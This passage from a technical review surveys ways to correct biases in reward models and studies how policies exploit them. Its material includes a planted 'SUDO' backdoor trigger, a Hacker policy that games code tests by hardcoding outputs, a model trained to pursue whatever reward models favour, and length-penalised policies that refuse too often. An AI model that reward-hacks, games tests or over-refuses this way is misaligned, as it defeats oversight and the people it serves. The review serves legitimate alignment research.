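| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | −30.6 | +1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | −23.1 | −1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | −22.6 | −0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | −27.1 | −0.8 |

The same procedure corrected a bias toward long answers in DeBERTa and a bias against them in the newer models, because it removes the direction whether the value head weights it positively or negatively. Accuracy on the original, unexpanded solutions changed by less than a point in the newer models and fell by 3.7 points in DeBERTa.

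Deleting the hedging direction also revealed that Skywork-Llama-8B tends to score hedged answers above direct ones on questions it cannot answer correctly. Before the deletion, a general penalty on hedging hid this tendency, and the model scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version on almost every MMLU question. After the deletion, it did so on 65% of the questions it could answer correctly and 34% of those it could not.

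The results for answer order were weaker. In multiple-choice questions, the deletion made accuracy depend significantly less on the position of the correct answer in three of the five models. When the options were part of an ordinary sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's gap on mathematics shrank only from 24 points to 19.

General accuracy changed little. The average score on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any deletion, 69.3% after deleting length or position, and 70.1% after deleting hedging. The researchers could statistically rule out only losses of 5 points or more, which is about the spread among the five best models on that benchmark's leaderboard.

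Fein and colleagues also compared the deletion with the fitted length trend on a task closer to actual use, in which a reward model picks the best of 64 answers to one prompt. On general prompts, correcting with the trend reduced the correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04, but the correlation among answers to the same prompt rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The deletion reduced the same-prompt correlation to 0.04. On mathematics, the chosen answers were correct 62.1% of the time with no correction, 62.8% with the deletion and 61.2% with the trend. Nearly all of the deletion's gain came from DeBERTa.

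For the general prompts, the researchers built a new probe from the longest and shortest answers instead of reusing the mathematics probe, because the examples used to build a probe affect how well it works. A developer may therefore need a new probe for each kind of prompt.

Liu and colleagues edit the value head instead of the hidden state:

u′ = u − λ × (u·c / c·c) × c.

Here u is the list of coefficients, c is the direction in which hidden states vary with a feature, and λ is the strength of the edit. When λ is 1, the edit has the same effect as deleting c. The directions were learned from a public preference dataset, and λ was chosen for each feature to change the scores as much as possible without reducing accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, a program selects the edits for the features that most affect its scores, without using human choices.

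Across five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on the Hard split of RM-Bench, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench (another test of bias) and 18.0 on the pairs in which style conflicts with the human choice. On those pairs, it rose from 33% to 51%, which is still about chance. The edits also outperformed two methods that retrain the reward model. All three tests focus on bias, so they provide little evidence of whether the edits make the models less accurate when a longer or more confident answer is better.

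### When a bias and a good reason share a direction

In the two-dimensional example, suppose adding a useful worked step to an answer moves its hidden state by (1, 0), which raises the score by 1 point. Part of this movement lies along p, so after the deletion the same step moves the hidden state by only (0.64, −0.48) and raises the score by 0.4 points. The deletion removes all the credit for length, but also 60% of the credit for the worked step. Deleting only half of the component along p would preserve 70% of the credit for the step, but also half of the credit for length. Removing the credit for length would leave the credit for worked steps unchanged only if those steps moved the hidden state at right angles to p.

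Agreement with the user presents this problem in a real model, because following a user's correct guess can help a model that would otherwise be wrong. Fein and colleagues tried deleting the direction that separates agreement from disagreement. On MMLU, AllenAI's model had followed 50% of wrong guesses on questions it could answer and 83% of correct guesses on questions it could not. After the deletion, these figures fell to 36% and 37%, so its use of correct guesses fell much more than its use of wrong ones. On mathematics, the share of wrong guesses it followed rose from 76% to 89%, while the share of correct guesses fell from 96% to 28%. Agreement with correct guesses decreased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

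The researchers also trained linear classifiers to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a correct one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77. In most of the models, the two kinds of agreement look nearly the same in the last hidden state, and no linear edit there can remove one and keep the other.

Statements of confidence are an intermediate case. Fully deleting the directions for "low", "medium" and "high" confidence raised the correlation between the confidence Skywork-Qwen-8B rewarded and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the same deletion reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while deleting half of each direction left it at 0.35. Full deletion does more damage when a feature is more strongly linked to a good reason for rewarding a response.

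Fein and colleagues conclude that a preference for the style of particular language models also resists correction with a single direction, because style is mixed up with content and its effect varies between prompts. Their evidence for this is less direct and comes from linear classifiers, which scored between 0.66 and 0.85 for style, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for length. But the classifiers for answer position, a bias they consider correctable, scored only about 0.65 in two of the models.

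### Switching off formatting features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid removing good reasons by using sparse autoencoder features, which are narrower than a single average direction. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type, and then remove only the markup, so both versions of each answer have the same words.

For each autoencoder feature, they calculated how much more active it was on the Markdown version, and how much this difference varied between answers. They ranked the features by

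average difference / variance of the difference,

after rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1. A feature ranks highly if it responds to formatting strongly and consistently, whatever the answer is about. They took the ten highest-ranked features, set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a response, and passed the autoencoder's reconstruction on to the next layer.

They tested this on six reward models based on Llama 3.1. For comparison, they took the average difference between the Markdown and plain hidden states and subtracted it from the hidden state at each layer. The table gives average accuracy on RM-Bench.

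| RM-Bench split | No correction | Ten features off | Average difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% | 52.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% | 60.8% |

Switching off ten features raised accuracy on the Hard split by 7.3 points and lowered it on the Easy split by 5.1 points. Some loss on the Easy split is expected, because these models had been getting credit for preferring the better-formatted response. The Normal split better measures the damage to judgments of content, and accuracy there fell by about 1 point.

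Sun and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that autoencoder features work better than deleting a direction. They attribute the collapse in the last column to entanglement and conclude that effective debiasing requires an autoencoder, but they subtracted the same vector from every response, whether or not it contained any formatting. Fein and colleagues remove only as much of a direction as each response has, and only in the last layer, which does much less damage.

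Most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3. This makes sense for features that detect asterisks or heading marks, but the researchers searched only layers 0 to 9. The public autoencoders they used were trained on the original Llama model and reconstructed the reward models' hidden states poorly in later layers. Formatting may have further effects in those layers that the search could not find.

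With 50 pairs, only three of the ten selected features matched those selected with 500, and overall accuracy fell by 3.9 points in the one model Sun and colleagues tested. Features transferred imperfectly between models. When they applied the ten features from a Skywork model to AllenAI's Tulu reward model, accuracy rose from 34% to 62% on the Hard split but fell from 92% to 54% on the Easy split. The method did work on a Gemma-based model using features selected for that model, and in a small test where polite phrases raised the scores of wrong answers.

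### Holding neurons at their medians

Shinoda and colleagues correct five biases at once: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the prompt. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they find the neurons whose activations at the last token correlate most strongly with each feature, positively or negatively. When the model scores a new response, they replace those neurons' activations with their median values. The neurons then have the same activations for any two competing responses, so they can no longer contribute to the difference between the scores.

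A search using the human choices in the 500 examples set the share of neurons to edit at 1.7% in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX. Most of the neurons that correlated strongly with the five features were in early layers, which agrees with the location of the formatting features in *SteerRM*.

The researchers emphasise that their method avoids the trade-offs of length corrections, but its effects were also much smaller. GRM's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 45.7% to 47.6% on the Hard split and fell by half a point on the Easy split. FsfairX's accuracy on the Hard split fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose by less than 0.2 points for both models.

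The corrected reward models then chose between responses, and two language models were trained on those choices with direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose by 1.5 to 2.7 points in three of the four combinations of reward model and language model, and fell by 0.6 in the fourth. An adjusted win rate, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long, rose in all four. A plain length penalty raised the adjusted rate more in every combination but lowered the ordinary win rate by 3 to 7 points. Correcting FsfairX did not reduce how often it chose the longer response, so at least some of these gains must come from something other than a weaker preference for length.

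### Correcting unstable preferences

Some biases appear only when someone looks for ways to mislead the model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests three changes that should not affect which response is better. In the first, GPT-4o rewrote the words that most affected the scores until the ranking flipped. The second added a warning to the better response and praise such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one. The third added the word "SUDO" to prompts given to a reward model that other researchers had deliberately corrupted so that this word would reverse its preferences. On HH-RLHF, rewriting flipped 31% to 53% of correct judgments, depending on the model. The added phrases flipped 27% to 76%, and the trigger word flipped 92%. Some of the flips caused by added phrases may be defensible, since a false warning makes a good answer worse.

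The study compares three patches, all based on hidden states from layer 12:

- Raw steering subtracts a multiple of the average difference between altered and ordinary hidden states.
- Feature steering switches off the 200 autoencoder features whose activation rises most when the text is altered.
- Residual correction adds a learned weighted sum of all the autoencoder features to the score. Training pushes this sum to restore the right ranking in altered pairs and to stay near zero in ordinary ones.

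The tests use only pairs that each model ranked correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, so an unpatched model scores 100% on the ordinary versions and 0% on the altered ones. The table gives results on HH-RLHF, averaged over four reward models for the rewriting and the added phrases. Each cell shows accuracy on ordinary pairs, then on altered pairs.

| Patch | Rewritten words | Added phrases | Trigger word |
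|---|---|---|---|
| Raw steering | 89% / 22% | 79% / 19% | 98% / 1% |
| Feature steering | 85% / 34% | 83% / 44% | 96% / 95% |
| Residual correction | 93% / 36% | 93% / 92% | 98% / 21% |

No single patch worked best in every case. Switching off features works well against a trigger word because the trigger activates only a small set of them. In a control experiment on the corrupted model, switching off 200 random features restored only 14% of the preferences that the trigger had reversed, which supports this explanation. Against rewriting, however, switching off random features worked almost as well as switching off the selected ones, restoring 34.8% compared with 35.4%. The study suggests that rewriting changes features closely entangled with the legitimate meaning of a response.

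The patches also differed in how they affected accuracy elsewhere. Feature steering reduced the RewardBench 2 accuracy of a Qwen-based model from 83% to about 60%, while residual correction trained on HH-RLHF kept it within half a point of the original. However, residual correction needs more supervision because it has to learn from several hundred altered pairs with known correct rankings. It is in effect a small second reward model added to the first. With warnings and praise it had not been trained on, its accuracy for a Llama-based model fell from 81% to 69%.

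### When a patch is the sensible choice

A patch is most suitable for a feature that should never count in the situations where developers will use the model. For example, neither a trigger word nor the order of the options should change which answer the model prefers. Removing such a feature doesn't deny an answer credit it deserves, provided that the patch affects little else. Length and agreement with the user are poor candidates for complete removal because they sometimes should count.

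A patch is safer when developers only rank a fixed set of responses, which they can spot-check, than when they train a policy against the scores. It can still be useful temporarily when a biased model is already in use and retraining would take weeks.

Developers can also use a patch to diagnose a bias. If deleting a direction corrects the errors and does little harm to other judgments, the bias is probably separate from the features the model should count. If the deletion also makes good judgments worse, as it did with agreement, developers need examples that teach the model when the feature matters.

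## How removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of responses, then train a policy that writes different ones. A correction may therefore remove a bias from all the test examples and still lead to a worse policy. Lamparth and colleagues study one way this can happen, which they call reward bias substitution. Developers remove the reward for one spurious feature, and the policy shifts toward another.

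### An example with three replies

Suppose a policy can give only three replies to a question and starts out equally likely to give each one. With β at 1, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^score, up to a common factor. Reply C scores 3 points, 2 of which are a bonus for length.

| Reply | Score | How often the policy gives it | Score without the bonus | How often the policy gives it |
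|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, hedged, right | 1 | 11% | 1 | 33% |
| B: short, confident, wrong | 1 | 11% | 1 | 33% |
| C: long, hedged, right | 3 | 79% | 1 | 33% |

With the bonus, the three multipliers are 2.7, 2.7 and 20.1, so C gets 79% of the probability. Without it, the three replies are equally likely. Removing the bonus makes long replies less common, as the developers intended, but it also triples the share of confident errors and lowers the share of right answers from 89% to 67%.

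The correction did not change the score of A or B. The reward model had always scored a confident wrong answer as high as a short, hedged right one, but this did less harm while the length bonus was drawing the policy to C, which happened to be right. A developer who checked only whether the scores still depended on length would conclude that the correction had worked.

Instead of putting the bonus back, the developers could take 2 points off B for being wrong. The policy would then answer correctly 94% of the time.

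### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained on the original scores with the one trained on the corrected scores. They check whether true quality changed, and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the one the developers targeted changed.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
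|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The three-reply example is a harmful substitution, because the policy became more confident and less accurate. A contaminated success is easy to mistake for a real one, since the policy does improve. A silent non-op can occur when the policy was barely exploiting the bias to begin with. The right-hand column covers changes in either direction, so it would also include a policy that became less confident.

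Overcorrection may occur because the correction was too large or because the feature was partly a good reason for a high score. Developers can tell these causes apart by applying different fractions of the correction. If some fraction gives a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too large, but if none does, the correction removed something useful.

The class can also depend on which examples the developers used to estimate the correction, a dependence Lamparth and colleagues call audit-distribution sensitivity. They simulated a reward model whose scores fell with length among very short responses and rose with length among longer ones. On audit examples of average length, the estimated coefficient for length was 1.0, and subtracting the estimated effect of length lowered true quality by 0.10. On much shorter examples, the estimated coefficient was −1.4, so the same procedure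 added a bonus for length, and true quality rose by 0.14. The reward model and starting policy were the same in both cases.

### Why an audit cannot tell the classes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test confined to the audit distribution can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Adding examples or features to the test doesn't remove this limit, and neither does knowing the true quality of every response in it.

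The proof constructs four situations with the same audit examples, reward model, correction and true reward, so any test on the audit examples must give the same result in all four. The situations differ only in the policy that the developers start from, and this difference puts each in a different class.

In the construction, each response has three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length. The features of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and length may be correlated with the other two. A reward for length then also increases whatever tends to accompany length, and removing the reward undoes that increase:

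change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

The table gives the four cases with β at 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
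| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the third case because longer responses are more confident there. If longer responses were more hedged, as in the three-reply example, removing the reward for length would make the policy more confident.

The result depends on the audit examples coming from somewhere other than the starting policy, as they do in standard benchmarks. A developer who sampled replies from the starting policy and knew β could predict the effect of training by multiplying each reply's frequency by e^score. In the three-reply example, this would reveal the rise in confident errors before training. The prediction becomes unreliable when the trained policy often produces replies that the starting policy rarely produces.

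The theorem also doesn't show how often audits mislead developers in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. A model's accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.75 with the quality of the responses it picked when choosing the best of several, and at 0.61 with the quality of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Audits therefore help show which reward model is better overall. Judging a correction is harder, because the developers have adjusted the scores to remove the bias that the audit measures.

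### What developers would have to measure

A second theorem states that developers can distinguish the classes if they also examine the responses of the policies trained before and after the correction. The proof is short because the classes are defined by the changes in true quality and in the spurious features, and developers can calculate both from those responses.

Developers can test a correction without a full training run. They can have a starting policy write several responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest corrected score, and compare the results with those for the original scores. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this, or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Developers should also report how widely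 the scores spread before and after the correction, because halving the spread has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty coefficient β, and the policy may change for that reason alone.

The theorem assumes that someone can measure true quality and has listed the spurious features. This is easy for factual questions but hard for advice or essays, where a language model used as a judge might share the reward model's biases.

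### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in actual training. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the audit by Fein and colleagues. The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, four in this case, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was

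reward = score − λ × (tokens / 100),

with λ at 0, 4 or 8. They ran 600 training steps for each value with four random seeds, for a total of 12 runs.

They then tested each policy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
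|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. At the highest penalty, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 43 points, up from 24 without one. Most of that increase came from a 15-point fall in accuracy, as confidence rose by only 4 points. The policy seems to have kept its knowledge, given its MMLU results, but it answered open-ended questions less accurately.

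The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and most of the changes at λ = 4 were not statistically significant. Sycophancy showed no clear trend. Without a penalty, the policy abandoned 58% of its right answers when the user questioned them, compared with 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to score the resulting, more confident answers higher. They did not measure whether a reward for confidence caused the change. The penalty may also have been too strong. Training without it lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, whereas training with the highest penalty left them 22 tokens shorter than before training. Shortening answers this much could reduce accuracy even if confidence had no effect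 on the reward. The result still counts as a harmful substitution under the paper's definitions because confidence changed, whether or not a reward for confidence caused the errors.

The reward model had other biases that a policy could exploit. In a separate audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite, it favoured 10 of 17 suspicious features that a strong language model judged undesirable, including invented quotations and triple spaces between words. They also cite an experiment in which policies trained with a length penalty became overcautious and refused too often. The researchers who ran it gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often an unpenalised policy refused.

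### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the fitted length trend and the deleted length direction, again by having five reward models pick the best of many answers. The trend correction removed most of the overall correlation with length, but it turned a mild preference for longer answers to general prompts into a preference for shorter ones in three of the four recent models. It also reduced the share of correct answers to school math problems from 71.5% to 67.9% with AllenAI's model.

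They also compared the answers the reward models chose for general prompts with and without each correction, adjusting for length. Correcting with the fitted trend made the choices of two of the five models worse. Deleting the direction improved the choices of four models but made those of AllenAI's model worse. Since nobody measured the other spurious features, the worse choices could reflect either substitution or overcorrection.

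In a survey of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, none reported enough evidence to show that the correction succeeded. Five showed the policy's true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the re-test. Another 12 reported that the policy improved, but not whether it had changed in other undesirable ways. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, although a length penalty is likely to change it. Some of these corrections may well have succeeded completely.

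### How far the theory depends on its assumptions

The classes depend on a fixed list of features. If a policy starts inventing quotations and nobody has listed that as a spurious feature, the correction could still count as a success. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a test can only rule out substitution among the features it measures. They also classify each feature as either spurious or relevant, although length is often partly both. Such features usually count as relevant, so a shift toward them doesn't count as substitution. The classes also compare only averages, so they would miss a change that made half of the responses more confident and the other half less confident.

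Linearity is a less serious limitation. The proof uses a linear reward and normal distributions because they make the policies easy to calculate, and the simplest correction subtracts a feature's linear reliance, which is its coefficient in the best linear prediction of the score. But the classes refer only to how the policies behave. Lamparth and colleagues also simulated rewards with a squared term and found cases of every class, and the length trend fitted in the re-test is nonlinear.

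The training experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. A more capable policy might shorten its answers without making them less accurate. It might also be better at finding other features to exploit.

### Biases that policies exploit together

In the theorem's construction, removing the reward for one feature strengthens another only if the two are negatively correlated in the starting policy's responses. If they are positively correlated, both decline. The correlation between the same two biases may vary from one setting to another.

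A length penalty, for example, might encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. However, when the models had to give a simple verdict separately, that verdict was not reliably associated with length.

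Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that corrections for the two biases can reinforce each other. They trained a policy, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model by any means. A second network, the Auditor, read the reward model's last hidden state and estimated the probability that a response deserved its score. The Hacker also received more reward when the Auditor failed to detect it, so each network had to improve as the other did.

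An Auditor trained only on sycophancy could also recognise responses that exploited length, and vice versa. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these Auditors scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the bias they had not trained on, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 on the one they had. The reward model's hidden states therefore seem to represent the two kinds of exploitation similarly. Part of this similarity may come from a difference in style between the Auditor's good and bad examples, since the good ones came from a preference dataset and the bad ones from the Hacker.

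Beigi and colleagues then trained new policies with the reward

reward = score × (Auditor's probability)^γ.

With γ at 2, a response keeps 81% of its score if the Auditor's probability is 0.9 but only 4% if it is 0.2. The scores must be positive, since multiplying a negative score by a fraction raises it. An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, and one trained on length reduced the sycophancy rate from 72.4% to 42.1%. Unlike a length penalty, this method can reduce the reward for any response that resembles exploitation, so a policy gains less by switching to a related bias.

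Protection was weaker for code gaming, in which a policy cheats to pass visible tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into a program. Auditors trained on code gaming did poorly on the other two biases, and auditors trained on those did poorly on code gaming, with scores of 0.55 to 0.62. Yet training the Hacker only on code gaming, with no reward for flattery, raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Since the reward model represents these exploits quite differently, similar representations can't fully explain why learning one increases the other. The policy may have learned something more general about how to earn rewards.

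### A policy that exploits errors it was never rewarded for

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately created a policy with such a general tendency. They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic articles, research papers and company memos that attributed 52 fictional errors to reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. Training on these documents did not noticeably change how often the model exploited the errors.

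Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and then with a simulated reward model that had those errors. They removed examples in which any of the other five could have come up, and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting those five. The trained model still began to exploit those five much more often.

The model also exploited new errors that it read about in a prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, including one that described reward models' preference for code blocks. When asked about a different article, which covered solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block. It followed such preferences more often when an article attributed them to reward models rather than to someone else. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward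 models rate highly.

If a policy has this tendency, correcting one error in the reward model removes one opportunity, but the policy will keep searching for others. The experiment did not test this directly, because the researchers never continued training after correcting an error. They also gave the model an explicit list of errors, whereas an ordinary policy would have to find them by trial and error or from information about reward models in its training data.

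Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the result depended on the training method. Direct preference optimization increased exploitation of the five held-out errors, but supervised training on high-reward responses reduced it. The researchers suggest that their filter may have missed some examples in which a held-out error could have been exploited but was not, and that supervised training taught the model to imitate them. For errors described in the prompt, the effect was small and uncertain, whereas in the original model the gap between following reward models and following others had grown by 11 percentage points over training.

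Sheshadri and colleagues also found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active during many exploits, such as adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films and urging users to vote. It was active on the documents describing the errors too, which suggests that the model had linked the errors. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers recorded when the feature was active but did not switch it off, so it may accompany the exploits without causing them.

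## Changing the weights through data, named features and user corrections

Developers who want a reward model to stop counting a feature can correct the labels, add a term to the training loss, or build the model so that its weights are readable and then edit them. They can also ask the people whose preferences it predicts to correct it. Each of these methods can also change other weights unintentionally.

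### Relabeling the pairs behind a bad preference

One feature had shown that LMArena voters disliked refusals, even correct ones, and Movva and colleagues used it to counteract that dislike. They ranked the pairs of responses by how strongly this anti-refusal feature was active, then swapped the labels of up to 1,000 top-ranked pairs so that the refusal became the preferred response. They trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on the original data and others on the corrected data.

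Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The original model scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it had learned to favour unsafe answers. On the other questions, including mathematics and following instructions, the change in accuracy was within the margin of error. The corrected model still scored far below public reward models trained on other data, which scored between 82% and 98% on the same safety questions, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues collected.

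This correction changes the learned weighting because the model learns from the new labels of those pairs instead of the original ones. It applies to the right cases only if the model learns that refusing toxic requests is good, rather than that refusing is good in general. The pairs at the top of the list mostly support the narrower lesson, but a developer who relabeled pairs much further down might start to include refusals of harmless requests.

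The swapped labels also no longer record what people chose. Movva and colleagues overruled votes they judged unsafe, so the correction depends on the developers' values. They also applied it to LMArena's leaderboard, which ranks language models by the votes they win. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A 112-point lead corresponds to winning about 66% of comparisons, so a small set of votes can change a ranking substantially.

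Relabeling one feature may leave the weights of related features unchanged. LMArena voters also preferred responses with sexual descriptions, and removing every pair that contained an explicit refusal left this preference just as strong.

### Letting only some weights differ between people

Some disagreements don't call for a correction, because people like different things. To find them, Movva and colleagues refitted their regressions with a separate coefficient for each person in the Community Alignment dataset. The coefficients varied most for writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

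The researchers then personalised the weight on paragraphs and kept all other weights fixed. They fitted a shared model to the half of the participants who had labeled the least. For each of the others, they started from the shared weight and adjusted it using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions of each person's remaining choices by up to 1.1%, measured by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. When only a few conversations were available, it helped to pick those in which the two responses differed most in format.

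The gain is small, and Movva and colleagues acknowledge that methods that can change every weight may achieve more. They limit the change because unrestricted personalisation could lead people into echo chambers. Suppose someone asks four questions about taxation and always picks the answer written in paragraphs, which also happens to agree with their politics. If every weight can change, the reward model may learn to favour political agreement, which can't happen if only the weight for paragraphs can change.

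The restriction doesn't reveal why the person chose those answers. If politics was the real reason, the model will wrongly attribute the choices to the paragraphs, since no other weight can change in response. The person then gets a format they didn't want, but this is easy to notice and does little harm. With so few choices per person, such mistakes are likely, so it makes sense to decide in advance which ones would be acceptable.

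### Penalising dependence on a named feature

Developers can also change the training loss without changing the labels. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim for a score that is counterfactually invariant to a feature such as length, meaning that the score would stay the same if only the response's length were different. Training for this directly would require pairs of responses that differ only in length, which are hard to write.

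They therefore use a condition that they can check on ordinary data, which is that scores should have the same distribution at every length. They sort responses into bins by length and compare the scores in each pair of bins using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The training loss is

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (sum of the MMDs between bins),

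where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Wang and colleagues point out that this condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose half of the prompts ask for essays and half for quick facts. A reward model gives long essays 1 point and short ones 0, and does the reverse for quick facts. In both length bins, half of the scores are 1 and half are 0, so the penalty is zero even though length affects every score. (This particular dependence on length might be reasonable.)

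The condition is necessary only if, in the data, length is unrelated to the parts of a response that length doesn't influence. In the earlier example with 200 answers, 80% of the long answers were correct and 20% of the short ones. A reward model that gave 2 points for correctness and nothing for length would average 1.6 points on long answers and 0.4 on short ones. The penalty would push this model to undervalue correctness, even though it already ignores length.

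A second version of the method reduces this problem by applying the penalty separately to the responses people chose and the ones they rejected. If people always chose correct answers in the example, every chosen answer would score 2 points whatever its length, so there would be nothing to penalise. Wang and colleagues call this version conditional and the first one unconditional.

They tested both penalties on sycophancy by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to a small dataset, where it opened the chosen response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. They then trained policies against the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 93% of the prompts, compared with 63% with the unconditional penalty and 20% with the conditional one.

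This is good evidence that the penalty can suppress a feature developers have named. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the user in these prompts always suggested the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true. A reward model could learn to ignore that phrase and still favour responses that accept a user's mistakes using different wording.

For length, policies trained with either version generally did better against their starting model than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Stronger regularisation also made the reward models rank shorter responses higher. Wang and colleagues interpret this as less bias toward length, but a reward model with no length bias would not rank short responses higher either.

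In a test on film reviews, the researchers arranged the training data so that positive reviews always mentioned a particular topic, such as music. The conditional version reduced the resulting bias most, but it lowered average accuracy on reviews that didn't mention the topic from 74% to 61%. The unconditional version reduced the bias less but raised that accuracy to 88%.

### Separating features without naming them

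A penalty of this kind can only remove a bias that someone has already identified. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model called CausalRM that doesn't need a named feature. It converts the final hidden state into two lists, one of 128 numbers and one of 512. The value head receives only the shorter list, which is meant to hold the reasons for people's choices. The longer list is meant to hold everything else, including the response's length and style.

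Several parts of the training encourage this division:

- A second head tries to predict people's choices from the longer list. Training improves this head but also adjusts the layers below it to make it fail, so that the longer list loses any information about which response people prefer.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original hidden state from both lists together, so the network can't simply discard what the value head doesn't use.
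- Two penalties limit how much information each list carries.

Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and with the MMD penalty. For mathematics, the MMD penalty targeted length. For dialogue, it targeted a planted phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", which opened 80% of the chosen and 20% of the rejected responses in training, but opened both equally often in the tests. The table gives accuracy on pairs from the same sources as the training data and on pairs from other datasets.

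| Reward model | Mathematics, same sources | Mathematics, other datasets | Dialogue with phrase, same sources | Dialogue with phrase, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The planted phrase lowered the standard model's accuracy on dialogue from the same sources by 11.4 points, compared with training and testing without the phrase. It lowered CausalRM's accuracy by 1.7 points. CausalRM's scores for correct mathematical solutions also varied less with length than scores with the MMD penalty. The standard deviation of the average score across length bins was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.09 with the penalty.

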